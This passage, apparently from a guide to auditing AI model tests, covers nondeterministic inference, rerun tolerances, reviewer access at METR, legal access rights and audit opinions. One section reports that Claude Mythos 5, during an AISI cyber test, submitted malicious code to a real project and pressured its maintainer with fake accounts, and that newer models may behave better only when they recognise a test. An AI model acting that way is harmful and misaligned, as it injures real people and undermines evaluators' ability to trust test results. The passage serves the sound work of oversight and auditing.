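The hacking test used a temperature of 1.0, so nobody would expect the same words twice. But answers can vary even at temperature zero.

The cause is rounding. If a chip keeps only three significant digits, its total for 1,000 + 4 + 4 depends on the order in which it adds them. If it works from left to right, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors keep more digits, but they do billions of such sums for every answer, and the order isn't always the same.

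The order of the additions can depend on how busy the service is. To save time, a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and some of its routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which may change the result slightly. Usually this makes no visible difference, but occasionally two tokens are almost tied and rounding determines which one is chosen. All the text after that point can then be different.

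The AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

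When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a trial with a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. Two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, have since added similar modes, and SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of about 34%.

This helps an auditor only if the developer used such a mode in the original test and has kept the same software and type of chip. Switching it on two years later would make the auditor's reruns match one another, but they could still differ from the original. The results of a hacking test can also vary because the target machine's replies contain times and process numbers that change on every attempt, so the model never receives quite the same input.

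The auditor should decide before the rerun how much difference to allow, and the right amount depends on what they are comparing:

- Hashes and regraded verdicts have to match exactly.
- When the auditor checks a logged answer against the same weights, settings and random seed, about 98% of the tokens should match, going by the DiFR experiments.
- Whole transcripts don't need to match at all.
- Total scores can reasonably differ by up to two standard errors. That is 14 tasks for one rerun compared with the five recorded runs, and eight tasks for the mean of five reruns.

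### The AI Security Institute's replay

An investigator can also change one detail of a test and run it again to find out why a model did something. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, somebody who repeated the test only five times would have a 31% chance of seeing no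 such run.

AISI's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, casts doubt on the excuse that the model thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. The original transcripts could not have settled the point because they show only how the model acted on the information it had at the time. AISI also needed a working model and the details of the scenario.

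Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The auditor in the example would have the same difficulty if B attacked less often than A, because B might be safer or just better at recognising a test. Rerunning A with the original prompts mostly avoids this problem, because A has the same reasons to suspect a test as it did the first time.

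### The product and the staff

The auditor next checks that the product runs B by recomputing a sample of its logged answers on the weights in B's manifest. The auditor also uses the bridging test to judge how far A's result applies to B.

Interviews work best near the end, when the auditor knows what to ask. The auditor should speak to the engineers separately and ask each to describe the test before showing them the record. In the example, somebody ought to mention restarting the practice network between runs 2 and 3. If an engineer remembers a sixth run, the auditor can check the list of computing jobs again. The auditor should also ask which other teams had access to the 200 tasks, since the testing team may not know what those teams did with them. Staff who say that nothing else happened may be mistaken or speaking out of loyalty, so their answers are more useful for finding gaps than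 for ruling them out.

Sometimes the opinions of staff are the main evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

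No one can rerun a survey like that two years later, when the staff have moved on and have used much better models, so the developer has to keep the exact questions, every answer, and a note of how it chose the 16 people. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues might disagree, at the 95% confidence level. An auditor who arrived soon enough could ask some of the 16 what they had tried to get the model to do.

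### What real reviewers have been allowed to see

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the closest things to an audit that a frontier developer has had. They mostly assess whether a risk argument is sound rather than whether files are genuine, but they show how much a review depends on access.

For its October 2025 review, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, along with other materials, so it could see exactly what was withheld from the public (METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). METR also received an unredacted version of the next such report, on Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the redactions for the public version and finds that the report generally represents its evidence clearly, though more analysis would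 improve some parts.

The review of 20 October 2026 drew on much less material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

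Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and trusted the safeguards and the training less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

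The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the public report would presumably have been more favourable, even with sound reasoning. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they couldn't compare its examples with the underlying transcripts or look for worse ones.

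Two weeks later, METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

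Readers can check little of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate concern, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

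METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Similarly, a party that withholds documents in a lawsuit usually has to list them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had also included a short statement that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

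Before starting work, the auditor in the example should insist on this right. A developer may have good reasons to withhold a transcript, but it rarely has a good reason to hide the fact that it did so.

### Access limits in law

These terms came from agreements between METR and the companies. From 2028, Illinois will give auditors a legal right of access, though the developer can require them to read everything on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies.

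Some of the procedure is still possible under those restrictions. The auditor can't copy down A's root hash, but they can bring the witnesses' copy with them and see whether it matches. Reading the transcripts is much harder, because a sample of 100 would take one person around 500 hours, or three months of full-time work in the developer's offices. The auditor would need an AI model to do most of the reading, and the developer might allow only its own. A ban on notes would also stop a second auditor from checking the first one's work. As a compromise, the developer could let the auditor encrypt their working papers, leave them on the premises and take away only the hash.

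The Illinois General Assembly's act gives the auditor a right of access to "materials" but doesn't mention staff or computer systems, so a developer might refuse interviews or refuse to let the auditor run A. The developer couldn't object that letting the auditor run A would count as deployment, because the act's definition excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation. To protect the auditor's independence, the act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results.

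The pending federal FRONTIER Act would give auditors better access. Under the U.S. House text, the annual compliance auditor would get timely access to records, personnel and systems as well as materials. That should cover interviews, and it would give the auditor a good argument for rerunning a test. But the developer could still ban notes and copies, as in Illinois.

The licensed verifiers who would assess the very largest developers would be in a stronger position. A developer could impose security rules on them only if the rules were reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A complete ban on notes would probably be hard to defend. The verifier would also send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't see the final report first and press for changes. Because verifiers would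 report at least every six months, they would see most transcripts while they were still recent.

### Grading the conclusion

Financial auditors have standard terms for an audit with gaps. They give a clean opinion if they saw enough and found nothing seriously wrong, and a qualified opinion if they are satisfied except on a stated point. If they couldn't see enough to judge, and the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, they issue a disclaimer, which means they give no opinion.

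An auditor of model tests could use the same terms, applying them to each claim separately. A single grade for the whole record would hide differences between claims. For example, the auditor may be certain which model the developer tested but not know how many times the developer ran the test.

| What the auditor did | The most they can conclude |
|---|---|
| Read only the developer's report | The argument is sound if the facts in it are true |
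| Checked the signatures, timestamps and witnesses' hashes | Nobody has changed the record since the date of the earliest outside copy |
| Rehashed the stored weights | The stored model is the one in the manifest |
| Checked a random sample of 100 transcripts and found nothing false | There are probably fewer than about 30 false transcripts of a kind the auditor could recognise |
| Ran the test five more times on A | A scores about 30% under the recorded settings |
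| Recomputed a random sample of the product's answers | The product was running B on the dates sampled |
| Compared the run list with job lists and interviewed staff | The auditor found no sign of other runs |

An auditor who completes every step can still say only that they found no sign of other runs. If the developer refuses to show the job lists, the report should record the refusal, its date and the reason the developer gave. The auditor should then give a qualified opinion, and the qualification should appear next to the 30% figure wherever the developer quotes the audit.
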